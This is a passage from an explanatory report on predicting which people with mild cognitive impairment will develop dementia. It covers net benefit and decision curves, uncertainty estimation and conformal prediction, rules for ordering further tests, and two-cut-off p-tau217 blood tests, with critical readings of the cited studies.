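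The Barcelona team's rule, which picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, does not account for these differences. The 2024 paper by Van Calster and colleagues rejects the rule, partly because it in effect sets the threshold at the share of patients who convert. In Bondade's cross-validated results, the rule gave a threshold of 32.0%, and 32.4% of the participants converted. That threshold comes from who joined ADNI and has nothing to do with what a doctor would do for a patient above it.

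### Does using the model help?

Net benefit combines the correct positive predictions and the false alarms into one number, using the threshold to weigh them against each other. For n patients and a threshold t:

net benefit = (converters found / n) − (false alarms / n) × t / (1 − t)

At a threshold of 20%, t / (1 − t) is 0.25, so four false alarms cancel out the benefit of finding one converter. In the earlier clinic, 150 of 1,000 patients convert, and the model finds 120 of them, with 212 false alarms. Its net benefit is 0.120 − 0.212 × 0.25, or 0.067. This is as good as finding 67 converters per 1,000 patients with no false alarms.

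Acting on all 1,000 patients would find every converter but raise 850 false alarms, for a net benefit of 0.150 − 0.850 × 0.25, or about −0.06. Acting on nobody always has a net benefit of 0. At this threshold, using the model is better than either.

A decision curve repeats the calculation over a range of thresholds, because doctors and patients weigh the errors differently. If the yes/no predictions in this clinic stay the same, the results are:

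| Threshold | Act on positive predictions | Act on everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 0.07 | −0.06 |
| 30% | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| 40% | −0.02 | −0.42 |

The predictions are useful only when the threshold for acting is a risk between about 4.5% and 36%, because about 4.5% of patients with a negative prediction develop dementia, as do about 36% of those with a positive one. Someone who would act at a risk of 3% should act whatever the model predicts, and someone who would act only at 40% should ignore a positive result. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) recommends agreeing on a reasonable range of thresholds first and then checking whether the model does best throughout it. The threshold should not be chosen because the model looks best there.

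Poor calibration lowers the net benefit because the wrong patients cross the threshold. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.87 and well-calibrated risks in a group where 50.6% convert, and a clinic uses it for patients of whom 17.8% convert. Assume the predictions follow the bell curves described earlier and the odds correction is exact. Without the correction, patients with a predicted risk of 20% have a true risk of 5%, so at a threshold of 20% the clinic would act on about 610 of every 1,000 patients, 170 of whom would convert. The correction would reduce the number acted on to about 290, of whom 135 would convert, and raise the net benefit from 0.06 to 0.10 without changing the AUC.

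Bondade reports that the model had a positive net benefit in the later participants both before and after recalibration, but gives three different values for the lowest threshold at which this was true (1%, 5% and 10%). The paper's net benefit of 0.195 at a threshold of 30% cannot be for those participants, because net benefit cannot exceed the share of patients who convert, which was 0.178 in that group. The figure presumably comes from the full cohort, where conversion was more common, so it is weak evidence of the model's value in a group where conversion is rarer.

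### Why the method may fail for anti-amyloid drugs

The threshold and the net benefit both assume that treatment helps everyone who would convert by about the same amount and harms everyone who would not by about the same amount, so that expected benefit rises with the risk of conversion. This is plausible for extra appointments or help with planning, but much less certain for lecanemab and donanemab.

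Vickers and colleagues explain how to set the risk threshold above which a preventive drug is worth taking. If the drug lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion, and the event is as bad as a serious side effect, the threshold is the added risk of the side effect divided by the proportional reduction. For example, a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks and seriously harms 1% of patients is worth taking if the patient's risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If the drug prevents 20% of heart attacks, the threshold falls to 5%.

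For lecanemab, the report's earlier assumption of a 30% reduction in conversion and the trial's 2.7-percentage-point excess of serious adverse events would give a threshold of 9%. This is only an illustration, because it treats dementia and an average serious adverse event as equally bad, and few people would. The threshold would also differ between patients if the drug's effects did. For someone with half the benefit and twice the harm, it would be 36%.

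The drugs' benefits and harms probably vary with predicted risk. Advanced disease and the APOE ε4 variant both raise the predicted risk, but the drugs seem to work less well in advanced disease and cause more brain swelling in ε4 carriers. A model with a good decision curve for conversion to dementia could therefore lead doctors to treat the patients who gain least.

Error counts are also a poor measure of how well predictions identify the patients these drugs might help. A positive prediction counts as a false alarm if a patient with amyloid develops dementia just after the prediction period, but as correct if another patient develops dementia within the period, mainly from Lewy body disease. Yet the drug might help the first patient more.

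Ideally, a model for treatment decisions would predict how much each patient would benefit from the drug. Building such a model requires data from randomised trials, because a cohort like ADNI has no comparable groups with and without the drug. Vickers and colleagues mention a version of decision curve analysis for these models.

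## How can a model tell that it is unsure about a patient?

A prediction about someone with MCI can be uncertain because the disease could take several courses, or because the training data included too few people like this patient. Researchers can measure both kinds of uncertainty and have a model make a prediction only when the uncertainty is low. Its predictions are then more often right, but fewer patients get one. In a Lisbon study, one such method raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.96 but gave only 21% of patients a definite prediction.

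### Uncertainty about the disease and about the model

Suppose a model predicts a 50% risk of dementia for each of two patients. The training data include hundreds of people like the first patient, and half of them developed dementia. The second patient is 58 and has epilepsy, and the training data include nobody similar, so the 50% is little more than a guess. Statisticians call the uncertainty about the first patient aleatoric and the uncertainty about the second epistemic.

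More training data would make the model less unsure about the second patient if it included people with epilepsy, because it would show how often they develop dementia. It would do little to reduce the uncertainty about the first patient, because data from a thousand more people like that patient would only confirm that half of them develop dementia.

Another test can help the first patient if its results differ between similar people who convert and those who don't. The Italian formula described earlier could put the same woman's risk at 37% or 58%, depending on her spinal fluid, MRI and EEG results. But no test removes all the uncertainty, because conversion also depends on later events, such as a stroke, and on when a doctor makes the diagnosis. With a three-year horizon, two people who were almost identical at the first visit can be classified differently because one was diagnosed after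 35 months and the other after 37. Korolev and colleagues' model identified 93.1% of the people who converted within six months, but only 71.3% of those who converted in the third year.

Sometimes the uncertainty comes from a test the patient has not had. A doctor would want to know whether the cause is a missing test or a hard case, because a missing test can be ordered. Schneuwly Diaz, Baghirova and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification*, point out that a model may give equally confident predictions with and without an important test. Their model, NITROGEN, therefore raises its uncertainty score when a test is missing, and raises it more if that test usually contributes a lot to the prediction.

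### Distance from the threshold

The simplest measure of uncertainty is how close the predicted risk is to the threshold. If the threshold is 50%, a prediction of 52% is much less certain than one of 95%. Korolev and colleagues tested this on their ADNI participants by withholding every prediction between 30% and 70%. This left predictions for about 73% of participants, and accuracy (here the average of sensitivity and specificity) rose from 79.9% to 87.4%. These figures imply that only about 60% of the withheld predictions would have been right, so the method did identify the less reliable predictions.

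Distance from the threshold is only useful if the predicted risks are roughly correct. In *Targeting the uncertainty of predictions at patient-level using an ensemble of classifiers*, Pereira, Cardoso and colleagues (2020) used only cognitive tests and demographic data to predict dementia in 402 people with MCI in Lisbon, 175 of whom developed it within four years. One of their models, naive Bayes, treats every test as independent evidence. Someone with a poor memory does badly on several memory tests, and naive Bayes counts the same weakness each time, which pushes the predicted risks towards 0 or 100%. For 86% of the patients, it gave a prediction with a stated certainty of at least 95%. Sensitivity and specificity among these patients were both about 84%, so roughly one in six of these predictions was wrong.

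Even with perfect calibration, this measure could not distinguish the two patients at 50%, because it uses only the predicted risk.

### Disagreement between models

Researchers can estimate this uncertainty with an ensemble, which is a set of models trained on different random samples of the same group of patients. The models' predictions for a patient tend to be close together if the data include many similar people, and far apart if there are few. For example, five models might predict a 48%, 50%, 50%, 50% and 52% chance of dementia for one patient, and 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% for another. Both sets average 50%, but the wider spread in the second suggests that the data include few people like that patient.

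The total uncertainty in a yes/no outcome can be split into two parts. If pᵢ is the risk from model i and p̄ is the average:

p̄ × (1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

The first part is the uncertainty that remains even if each model is right about the risk, and the second is the disagreement between the models. For the patient with epilepsy, disagreement accounts for 0.08 of the total of 0.25, or 32%. For the other patient, it accounts for less than 0.1%.

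*Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (Hariharan, Gowda and Anala, 2026) used five models in this way to forecast test scores and brain volume in ADNI over five years. Among people with MCI, disagreement between the models accounted for 26.7% of the uncertainty in the future CDR score. The paper's figure for all participants together, 10.3%, is inconsistent with its figures for the separate diagnoses, which average about 20%. On any of these figures, most of the uncertainty was about the course of the disease, so a larger cohort with the same tests would remove less than half of it.

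However, disagreement between models probably understates the uncertainty caused by gaps in their training data. Five models trained on ADNI have all learned from the same mostly white and highly educated participants, so they can all make the same wrong prediction for a patient from a different background.

A Venn-ABERS predictor measures something similar with a single model. It gives each patient two risks. It calculates the first, p₀, by adding the patient to the data as a non-converter and refitting the isotonic regression that turns the model's scores into risks. It calculates the second, p₁, in the same way, but with the patient added as a converter. If the data include many patients with similar scores, adding one more hardly changes the fit, and the two risks might be 48% and 52%. If the data include few such patients, the risks might be 30% and 80%.

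Doctors would usually want one number, and a standard formula combines the two:

risk = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁)

Combining risks of 30% and 80% in this way gives 53%. This single figure doesn't show the wide gap between the two risks, which was the sign that the model was unsure. Pereira and colleagues note that the method's mathematical guarantee of calibration also no longer applies to the combined figure.

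### Patients unlike the training data

A model can give a confident prediction for a patient unlike anyone it was trained on. In logistic regression, the predicted risk moves towards 0 or 100% as a measurement becomes more extreme, whether or not the training data include such values. A 50-year-old with a severe head injury might remember one word from a list of 15 and get a very high predicted risk of Alzheimer's dementia. The risk would be far from the threshold, and an ensemble of similar models might well produce similar predictions.

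Finding such patients requires a separate check on their measurements. One simple check is to calculate how far a patient's results are from those of the ten most similar people in the training data. A clinic could flag anyone who is further away than 99% of the training patients are from their own nearest ten. The check detects only differences that appear in the recorded measurements. For example, it will miss a patient with a head injury if the model has no input for head injuries and the patient's scores are within the usual range.

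Filling in missing data can also hide how unusual a patient is. Hariharan and colleagues tested their models on 300 people from OASIS-3, a research cohort at Washington University. OASIS-3 lacked six of the test scores that the models needed, so the researchers gave everyone the ADNI average, which may have made these people look more typical than they were. Even so, disagreement between the models was 21 to 47% higher than in ADNI, depending on the measure, while the estimated uncertainty about the disease course changed by less than 10%. A similar rise in disagreement across a clinic's patients would be a warning that they differ from the training data.

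### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible outcomes: "will convert", "will not", or both. A set with both outcomes means that the prediction is uncertain. The version that Bondade used, with a target of 90%, has four steps:

1. **Score.** Measure how badly each outcome fits the patient. If the predicted risk is p, the score is 1 − p for conversion and p for no conversion. At a risk of 70%, conversion scores 0.3 and no conversion scores 0.7.
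2. **Calibration set.** Take patients with known outcomes who played no part in training the model, and calculate each one's score for what actually happened.
3. **Cut-off for each class.** Put the converters' scores in order, lowest first. With n converters, the cut-off is the score in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. For 99 converters, that is the 90th lowest score. Do the same separately for the non-converters.
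4. **Resulting set.** For a new patient, include every outcome whose score is no higher than the cut-off for that class.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.80 for converters and 0.45 for non-converters. The set includes "will convert" if 1 − p is at most 0.80, that is, if the risk is at least 20%. It includes "will not" if the risk is at most 45%. A patient with a risk below 20% gets only "will not", one with a risk above 45% gets only "will convert", and anyone in between gets both. With two possible outcomes, conformal prediction amounts to choosing two risk thresholds from the data. If the cut-offs are low enough, a patient may fit neither class and get an empty set.

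The guarantee is about coverage, the share of patients whose true outcome lies in their set. At least 90% of people who will convert will get a set that includes conversion, and at least 90% of people who will not convert will get a set that includes non-conversion. This is because, if a new converter comes from the same population as the 99 converters in the calibration set, the new person's score is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or badly calibrated, though a poor model produces more sets that contain both outcomes.

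The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets a clinic might draw. With any one set of 99 converters, coverage among future converters would usually be between 83% and 95%.

The guarantee holds only if, within each class, new patients resemble the calibration patients. The conversion rate can differ, because each class has its own cut-off. But if non-converters with little schooling, for example, get higher predicted risks than the non-converters in ADNI, more than 10% of them could be labelled "will convert".

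The scores in Bondade's version depend only on the predicted risk, so they also cannot show that a patient is unlike the training data. The person with the head injury, for example, would get a firm prediction of "will convert".

### What the guarantee does not promise

A 90% guarantee does not mean that 90% of the firm labels are right. Suppose 180 of 1,000 patients convert and coverage is exactly 90% in each class. Up to 10% of the 820 non-converters, or 82 people, can then be labelled "will convert". The results might look like this:

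| Set | Converters | Non-converters | Share who convert |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Will convert" | 100 | 82 | 55% |
| "Will not" | 18 | 600 | 3% |
| Both | 62 | 138 | 31% |

Only 55% of the "will convert" labels are right, although the guarantee holds for both classes. The guarantee applies to the share of people with a given outcome whose prediction set includes that outcome. A patient who has just been told "will convert" needs to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of people given that label who do convert, and the guarantee sets no minimum for that.

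A method can also meet its target and still give a doctor little useful information. *Dual-Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Prognostication* (Moayedikia, Fin and Wiil, 2025) used data from US Alzheimer's centres to predict how fast people would decline, with a 95% interval around each prediction. These intervals can be judged in the same way as those from conformal prediction, although the paper used a different method. They contained the true rate of decline for 94.6% of the test participants, very close to the 95% target. Yet the predictions explained only 5.6% of the variation in that rate, and the intervals were on average almost three points wide on the 18-point CDR scale. The paper's example of what a doctor might tell a patient is a yearly worsening of 0.5 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 0.8. An interval of average width around the same prediction would run from about −1 to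 2, which ranges from clear improvement to rapid decline.

### What happened when ADNI's participants changed

Bondade first tested the conformal method on participants from the same population, where coverage was 90.4%. The method used the same people for training and calibration in rotation. When the target is 90%, the proven minimum coverage for such methods is closer to 80%, so the paper overstates this result by calling it formally guaranteed. In practice, coverage is usually close to the target, as it was here.

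Bondade then applied the cut-offs from ADNI's first phase to the 411 later participants, of whom far fewer converted, and coverage was 96.9%. Bondade rightly describes this as an observation and not a guarantee, since the two groups differ, but also presents it as comfortably above the target. Coverage that is too high leaves fewer people with a firm prediction. Of the later participants, 58.3% got "will not", 38.1% got both outcomes, and only 3.6%, or about 15 people, got a firm "will convert". Even if all 15 of those predictions were right, only about one in five of the roughly 73 people who converted got a firm warning.

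The likely cause is that the later participants had milder symptoms. In the first phase, even people who did not convert had fairly high predicted risks, so the risk needed to rule out "will not convert" was set high. Hardly anyone in the later phases reached it. Bondade reports coverage of 98.8% for non-converters, well over the target, and 91.8% for converters. When Bondade drew the calibration and test patients at random from the same pool, 23.9% got "will convert" and 30.2% got both labels.

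Coverage can also be high on average but low at particular clinics, because a guarantee for a whole population does not extend to each clinic in it. Among the ten largest sites in the later phases, coverage was at least 92% at nine and 77% at the other. That site had only 13 participants, three of whom were not covered, so its low coverage could be due to chance.

In 2017, Pereira's group published a conformal model for predicting conversion from MCI to Alzheimer's dementia, and it extended the work in the 2020 paper. Bondade's results are therefore not the first individual-level guarantee of this type for that task, although Bondade describes them that way. Bondade may have been the first to use the version with a separate calibration set, which is a much narrower claim.

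Tassopoulou, Stamouli and colleagues also used the method earlier in a related way, in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025). They put conformal bands around forecasts of brain volume, with separate guarantees for different groups of patients. They used the lower edge of the band, a pessimistic forecast, to find people at risk of progressing to Alzheimer's disease. This identified 17.5% more high-risk people than the standard approach, which uses only the rate of change. But a pessimistic forecast flags more people by design, so the gain is worth having only if false alarms did not rise as much.

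### Accuracy against answer rate

Pereira and colleagues compared several measures of uncertainty on the same Lisbon patients. They kept only the predictions that reached a chosen level of certainty and calculated the AUC among the patients who still had one. At a level of 0.90, the results for two of their models were:

| Model and measure of certainty | AUC, all patients | AUC, answered patients | Answer rate |
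|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, its own probabilities | 0.87 | 0.88 | 90% |
| Naive Bayes, Venn-ABERS | 0.86 | 0.96 | 17% |
| Naive Bayes, conformal | 0.87 | 0.96 | 21% |
| Logistic regression, its own probabilities | 0.87 | 0.93 | 41% |
| Logistic regression, conformal | 0.87 | 0.96 | 21% |

The naive Bayes probabilities were so overconfident that the threshold excluded few patients and barely raised the AUC. Conformal prediction corrected this, but gave no definite prediction for 79% of patients. Plain logistic regression may be the better choice, since it gave predictions for about twice as many patients with only a slightly lower AUC.

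The conformal rows come from "forced" predictions, in which the method always picks the outcome that fits better and so loses the formal guarantee. A set-based version, which according to the paper keeps the guarantee, gave almost the same result for naive Bayes, with an AUC of 0.97 and an answer rate of 19%.

An answer rate of 21% is lower than a 90% conformal target normally requires. Bondade's sets had the same target and came from a model with a similar AUC, but they gave a definite prediction for about 70% of ADNI participants and 62% of the later ones. The difference is probably due to how Pereira and colleagues measured certainty. They used credibility, or how typical a patient is of the predicted group, and only unusually typical patients reach 0.90. Five of their six models had an answer rate of 20 or 21% at this level, although the AUCs for all patients ranged from 0.77 to 0.87.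 This suggests that the answer rate depended mostly on the measure and very little on how good the model was.

The researchers combined the conformal predictions of four models, using the most certain one for each patient, to answer for more patients. In Lisbon this gave an AUC of 0.95 with an answer rate of 28%. In 265 ADNI participants, 122 of whom developed dementia within four years, the AUC was 0.98 and the answer rate was 32%. Lowering the confidence level to 0.80 raised the ADNI answer rate to 57%, with an AUC of 0.95.

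The ADNI result shows that the approach also works on North American data. But the researchers trained new models on the ADNI participants, so the result is not evidence that a model from Lisbon works in ADNI. The AUC of 0.98 is also imprecise because it comes from only about 85 people, tested in five groups of about 17.

These high AUCs apply only to the patients whose outcomes were easiest to predict. Pereira and colleagues argue that clinicians would prefer fewer errors to more predictions, which is reasonable if a wrong prediction does serious harm. But the patients who get a definite prediction are probably the ones a specialist would find easiest to judge. If someone has very poor memory scores and already struggles with everyday tasks, a confident prediction may add little to what the doctor thought. The patients doctors most need help with are more likely to be among those who get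 no prediction, and the clinic still has to decide what to do for them.

### Are the flagged cases really the errors?

An uncertainty measure is useful only if the predictions it flags are wrong more often than the rest. Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues tested this with NITROGEN on 882 ADNI scans. The task was to tell healthy people from people with Alzheimer's dementia, which is easier than predicting conversion. The model withheld an answer for the 14% of scans with the highest uncertainty. Its answers would have been correct for 63.5% of those scans, compared with 90.0% of the others. By these figures, the withheld scans contained about 46 of the 122 errors, so most of the errors were in the answers the model gave.

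The adjustment for missing tests contributed little. Without it, the model withheld predictions for 12% of the scans and classified 89.3% of the rest correctly. Some or all of the small improvement from the adjustment may have come from withholding more predictions. The researchers also appear to have chosen the size of the adjustment using the same scans, which would make the result look better than it should.

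The NITROGEN study tested the adjustment only in ADNI, although a test outside ADNI would have mattered more. On OASIS-3, the AUCs of NITROGEN and the comparison models fell from above 0.91 to about 0.70, and every model's calibration got worse. No one in OASIS-3 had spinal fluid results, so that cohort would have been a demanding test of whether the adjustment helps.

Hariharan and colleagues checked the flagged cases in OASIS-3. Their models predicted whether a person's diagnosis at the next visit would be normal cognition, MCI or dementia. Average accuracy across the three diagnoses fell from 88.3% in ADNI to 74.9% in OASIS-3. Disagreement between the models was still a useful warning sign in this new cohort, because the 30% of records flagged for the most disagreement contained about 61% of the errors. If a quarter of all predictions were wrong, which is roughly what the accuracy suggests,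 then about 51% of the flagged predictions were wrong, but so were about 14% of the others.

This is the best evidence of the three that uncertainty estimates still work in new patients, but it is limited for MCI. In the OASIS-3 data that Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues used, only 49 of 2,675 scans came from people with MCI, so there were probably few among the 300 people in this test. Predicting the next diagnosis is also easier than predicting conversion over three years, because most people's diagnosis stays the same from one visit to the next. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would follow people with MCI at an outside clinic for the full prediction period and compare the error rates of flagged and unflagged predictions.

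## What should happen to patients whose prediction is uncertain?

When a prediction about someone with MCI is uncertain, a clinic can order another test, refer the patient to a specialist, or wait and assess them again. Another test is worth doing only if its result could change what the doctor or patient does next, and that possibility justifies the cost and discomfort.

### Testing only the patients in the middle

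A simple referral rule has four steps:

1. Predict everyone's risk from cheap information, such as age and a short memory test.
2. Choose a band of risks that count as uncertain.
3. Give the patients inside the band a further test.
4. Recalculate their risk with the result. Everyone else keeps the first prediction.

A further test is unlikely to change the outlook much for someone whose risk is already very low or very high, so one approach is to test only the people in between. Van Maurik, Rhodius-Meester and colleagues (2021), in *Biomarker testing in MCI patients*, tried this on 402 people with MCI at the Amsterdam memory clinic, 189 of whom developed dementia over an average of three years. The first prediction used only age, sex and the MMSE, and the further test measured amyloid and tau in CSF.

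Every patient had already had a lumbar puncture, so the researchers could compare different bands in the same people. They ranked the patients by first predicted risk and used the CSF results of only the 10% in the middle. They then widened the band to 20%, 30% and so on until it included everyone. They concluded that half was enough:

| CSF results used | Harrell's C | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
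| Nobody's | 0.60 | 0.198 |
| Middle half of patients | 0.67 | 0.190 |
| Everyone's | 0.70 | 0.186 |

Testing the middle half gave about 70% of the improvement in ranking. Adding hippocampal volume to the first prediction made little difference, and the middle half was still the best band to test.

The choice of patients mattered less than these figures suggest. The Brier score is an average over patients, so testing a random half should give about half of the full improvement, which would bring the score to 0.192. Testing the middle half brought it to 0.190. Testing a random half would therefore have achieved roughly three-quarters of the same gain.

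The researchers then applied the same risk limits to 221 people with MCI in a Swedish study, BioFINDER. The rule selected 51% of them for a CSF test, or 48% if the first prediction included the hippocampus, and the results were again close to those from testing everyone. However, van Maurik and colleagues point out that the Swedish patients had similar risks to the Amsterdam ones. The prediction models also came from the team's 2019 study, which included patients from both places, so neither group was a fully independent test.

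Two patients in the paper show how the rule works. A 70-year-old woman with an MMSE of 28 had an initial three-year predicted risk of 49.7%, which was inside the band, so the rule called for a CSF test. The result lowered her risk to 17.8%. A 54-year-old man with an MMSE of 29 and a hippocampal volume of 7 cm³ had an initial risk of 14.0%, which was below the band. His CSF result would have lowered it only to 9.2%, which the researchers did not consider a meaningful change.

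### Confident predictions can be wrong too

The rule's weakness is that it relies on the first model to identify the patients who don't need a test, and that model ranked patients only a little better than guessing (Harrell's C of 0.60).

It also sorted men and women very differently. Of the 164 women, 45% had risks above the band and 6% below it. Of the 238 men, 11% were above it and 39% below. Yet 54% of the women and 42% of the men developed dementia, a much smaller difference. Many men probably missed a test because the model wrongly rated them as low-risk.

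The spinal fluid results support this. Low amyloid in spinal fluid is a sign of Alzheimer's disease, because the protein is collecting in the brain instead. Amyloid averaged 995 pg/mL in patients below the uncertain band (low risk) and 768 pg/mL in those above it (high risk), but levels varied widely within both groups. If the levels in each group follow a bell curve, about 23% of low-risk patients had less amyloid than the average high-risk patient, and about 17% of high-risk patients had more than the average low-risk patient. A spinal fluid test might have corrected some of these predictions, but these patients would not have had one under the rule.

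The middle band of a clinic's own patients also covers different risks at different clinics. Where only 15% of patients develop dementia, the middle half might have risks of 8 to 20%, and few of them are about as likely to develop it as not. If the clinic used the Amsterdam risk limits instead, it might test hardly anyone.

Finally, the rule uses only the predicted risk, so it does not identify patients who are unlike the training data. For the 58-year-old with epilepsy in the earlier example, adding another test result to the same model would not help much. That patient needs a specialist's assessment, whatever risk the model predicts.

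### When is another test worth doing?

A better rule uses the value of information, which decision theory defines as the expected benefit of deciding after a test minus the expected benefit of deciding now. If no possible test result would change the decision, this value is zero, however uncertain the prediction is.

The calculation builds on the action threshold t, the risk above which acting does more good than harm. If helping one person who would convert counts as 1, then for a patient with risk p:

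benefit of acting = (p − t) / (1 − t)

Not acting has a benefit of 0. Suppose a test has several possible results, where result r has probability qᵣ and would change the risk to pᵣ. Then:

value of the test = Σ qᵣ × max(0, (pᵣ − t) / (1 − t)) − max(0, (p − t) / (1 − t))

For example, take a CSF test that is abnormal in 84% of people who will convert and 36% of people who will not. For a patient with a 50% risk, an abnormal result raises the risk to 70% and a normal one lowers it to 20%. For a patient with a 25% risk, the revised figures are 44% and 8%. The table gives the value of testing 100 such patients, in the same units as net benefit (converters found with no false alarms):

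| Threshold for acting | Patients with a 50% risk | Patients with a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1 |
| 30% | 6 | 9 |
| 60% | 15 | 0 |

If the threshold for acting is a 10% risk, which might suit an extra appointment, the test doesn't help the patients with a 50% risk because the doctor would act whatever the result. At a threshold of 30%, the test helps the patients with a 25% risk more than those with a 50% risk, but a band around 50% could easily exclude the patients at 25%. At a threshold of 60%, which might suit selling a house, the test helps only the patients with a 50% risk.

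The cost and discomfort of the test must be subtracted from these values. If a patient thinks a lumbar puncture is as bad as losing 5% of the benefit of a correct decision, each value falls by 5. The test is then barely worthwhile for a patient with a 50% risk when the threshold is 30%.

At a threshold of 10%, the CSF result would have changed the decision for the Amsterdam man outside the band, whose risk fell from 14.0% to 9.2%, but not for the Amsterdam woman inside it, whose risk stayed above the threshold, at 17.8%. Van Maurik and colleagues acknowledge that doctors should specify what a test is for, and that the Brier score may not be the best measure for clinical decisions.

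For lecanemab and donanemab, a band of predicted risk is the wrong basis for referral, because eligibility depends on confirmed amyloid.

Few doctors will do the full calculation during an appointment, but they can ask what they would do differently after each possible result. The Alzheimer's Association (2025), a US charity, includes a simple version of this question in the summary of its guideline on blood tests. Under it, doctors do not test a patient who could not have an anti-amyloid drug, unless the doctor or patient has another reason for wanting to know about Alzheimer's pathology. The summary also advises caution about testing people with a short life expectancy or an obvious temporary cause of their symptoms.

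### Blood tests with two cut-offs

Doctors can use a similar procedure to find out whether a patient has amyloid, starting with a blood test for p-tau217. A level below the lower of two cut-offs means amyloid is unlikely, and a level above the upper one means it is likely. Patients whose level is between the cut-offs then have a CSF test or amyloid PET.

Researchers often set the lower cut-off so that 95% of people with amyloid score above it, and the upper one so that 95% of people without amyloid score below it. Stricter cut-offs give fewer wrong answers but leave more people between the two. In one study described in *Cut-points and gray zones* (Hazan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), this middle zone held from 13.5% to 41.0% of participants, depending on how strict the cut-offs were.

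*Analytical and clinical validation of a high accuracy fully automated digital immunoassay* (2025) reports one of the larger tests in people with symptoms. Quanterix, which sells the blood test, measured p-tau217 in 873 people with MCI or Alzheimer's dementia, and 30.9% had results between the cut-offs. The test agreed with PET or CSF results in 90.7% of the others. Of 1,000 such patients, about 309 would need a further test, 627 would get a correct answer and 64 a wrong one.

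These figures are probably slightly too good, because they include the people whose results Quanterix used to set the cut-offs. They also differed between the two cohorts. About 25% of the Amsterdam patients were in the middle zone, compared with about 36% in Bio-Hermes, an older and more ethnically diverse group recruited from the community.

Earlier results looked better partly because many participants had no cognitive impairment. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Plasma Phosphorylated Tau 217 Immunoassay for Alzheimer Disease*, Ashton, Brum and colleagues (2024) estimated that using two cut-offs would reduce confirmatory testing by about 80%, but two-thirds of their 786 participants were cognitively unimpaired.

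Laboratories also disagree about cut-offs, even for the same test. In *Performance of the Lumipulse plasma p‐tau217 assay*, Algeciras‐Schimnich, Ashrafzadeh‐Kian and colleagues (2025) report that the Mayo Clinic uses 0.185 and 0.325 pg/mL for Fujirebio's Lumipulse p-tau217 test, chosen so that no more than 20% of results fall between them. The cut-offs in *Plasma p-tau217, quantified by the fully automated LUMIPULSE G platform, outperforms p-tau181* are 0.14 and 0.43. A patient with a level of 0.35 would test positive with the Mayo Clinic's cut-offs but need a lumbar puncture or scan with the others.

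Using cut-offs from another cohort can lead to the wrong treatment. Howe, Britton and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical application of plasma P-tau217 to assess eligibility for amyloid-lowering immunotherapy*, tested 50 patients at a US memory clinic. With the clinic's own cut-offs, 10% had borderline results. Cut-offs from a Swedish cohort gave more false positives, which could have led doctors to treat people who had no amyloid.

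A second blood test can reduce the number of people who need a lumbar puncture or PET scan. Pascual-Lucas, Sarasa and colleagues (2026), in *Plasma biomarker strategies to reduce diagnostic uncertainty in p-tau217–based assessment*, measured p-tau217 in 186 people with MCI in Madrid. The results of 51 people (27.4%) fell in the uncertain middle zone. For those 51, the researchers also used the ratio of p-tau217 to a form of amyloid in the blood. This classified 25 correctly and one wrongly, and left 25 (13.4% of all patients) uncertain. However, the researchers chose the cut-offs using the same small group, and several of the researchers work for the company behind the amyloid test.

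### The guideline and the newly approved tests

The Alzheimer's Association guideline sets standards for two uses of a blood test in specialist clinics. For triage, the test needs a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 75%. A negative result then makes Alzheimer's pathology unlikely, and a positive one needs confirmation by CSF or PET. To replace CSF and PET, a test needs at least 90% on both measures. The Association bases both recommendations on what it rates as low-certainty evidence.

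The Alzheimer's Association's guideline covers only tests with a single cut-off, and most of these do not meet the standard for replacing CSF and PET. The Association did not assess the use of two cut-offs, although it notes that some tests might meet that standard with them. In July 2026, its *Clinical Practice Guideline* page still listed the same two recommendations.

The options differ in how many further tests they require and how many errors they produce. The first two rows of this table assume that half of 1,000 patients have amyloid. The third uses the Quanterix results, from a group in which 57% had amyloid. All three rows assume that CSF and PET results are always correct.

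| Strategy for 1,000 patients | Sent for CSF or PET | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Triage test that just meets the standard | 575 | 50 |
| Replacement test that just meets the standard | 0 | 100 |
| Two cut-offs, as in the Quanterix study | 309 | 64 |

Using two cut-offs looks like a reasonable compromise, with far fewer referrals than triage and fewer errors than a single cut-off. However, CSF and PET are sometimes wrong. Hazan and colleagues report that approved CSF tests did not fully agree with PET, with results ranging from 97% sensitivity and 84% specificity for one test to 88% sensitivity and 92% specificity for another.

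Positive blood test results are less reliable when fewer patients have amyloid. The Association calculates that if 30% of patients have it, only 61% of positive results on the triage test are correct. A test that just meets the higher standard would raise this to 79%, but about one in five positive results would still be wrong.

US regulators have since cleared two more blood tests, bringing the total to four (Alzheimer's Association, 2026). They cleared PrecivityAD2, for people as young as 40, on 20 August 2026 and Roche's Elecsys pTau217 four days later (Psychiatric News, *FDA Clears Two New Blood Tests to Detect Alzheimer's in Adults*, 2026). The Roche test matched PET scans in 88% of participants with cognitive impairment. It has two cut-offs and is for people aged 55 and over with signs or complaints of cognitive decline (Meglio, *FDA Clears Roche's Single-Biomarker Elecsys pTau217 Blood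 Test for Alzheimer Disease*, 2026). Both general practitioners and specialists can use it, and an intermediate result calls for further testing. The test received European approval in May (Roche, 2026).

### A positive amyloid test does not show when dementia will come

These blood tests show whether someone probably has amyloid, but they don't show whether dementia will follow within three years. Meglio reports that Roche has not established that its test is safe or effective for predicting dementia.

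Even a clearly positive or negative blood test can leave a patient's prognosis uncertain. In the INTERCEPTOR study, most patients with abnormal amyloid did not develop Alzheimer's dementia during follow-up. A negative result does not rule out dementia from another cause.

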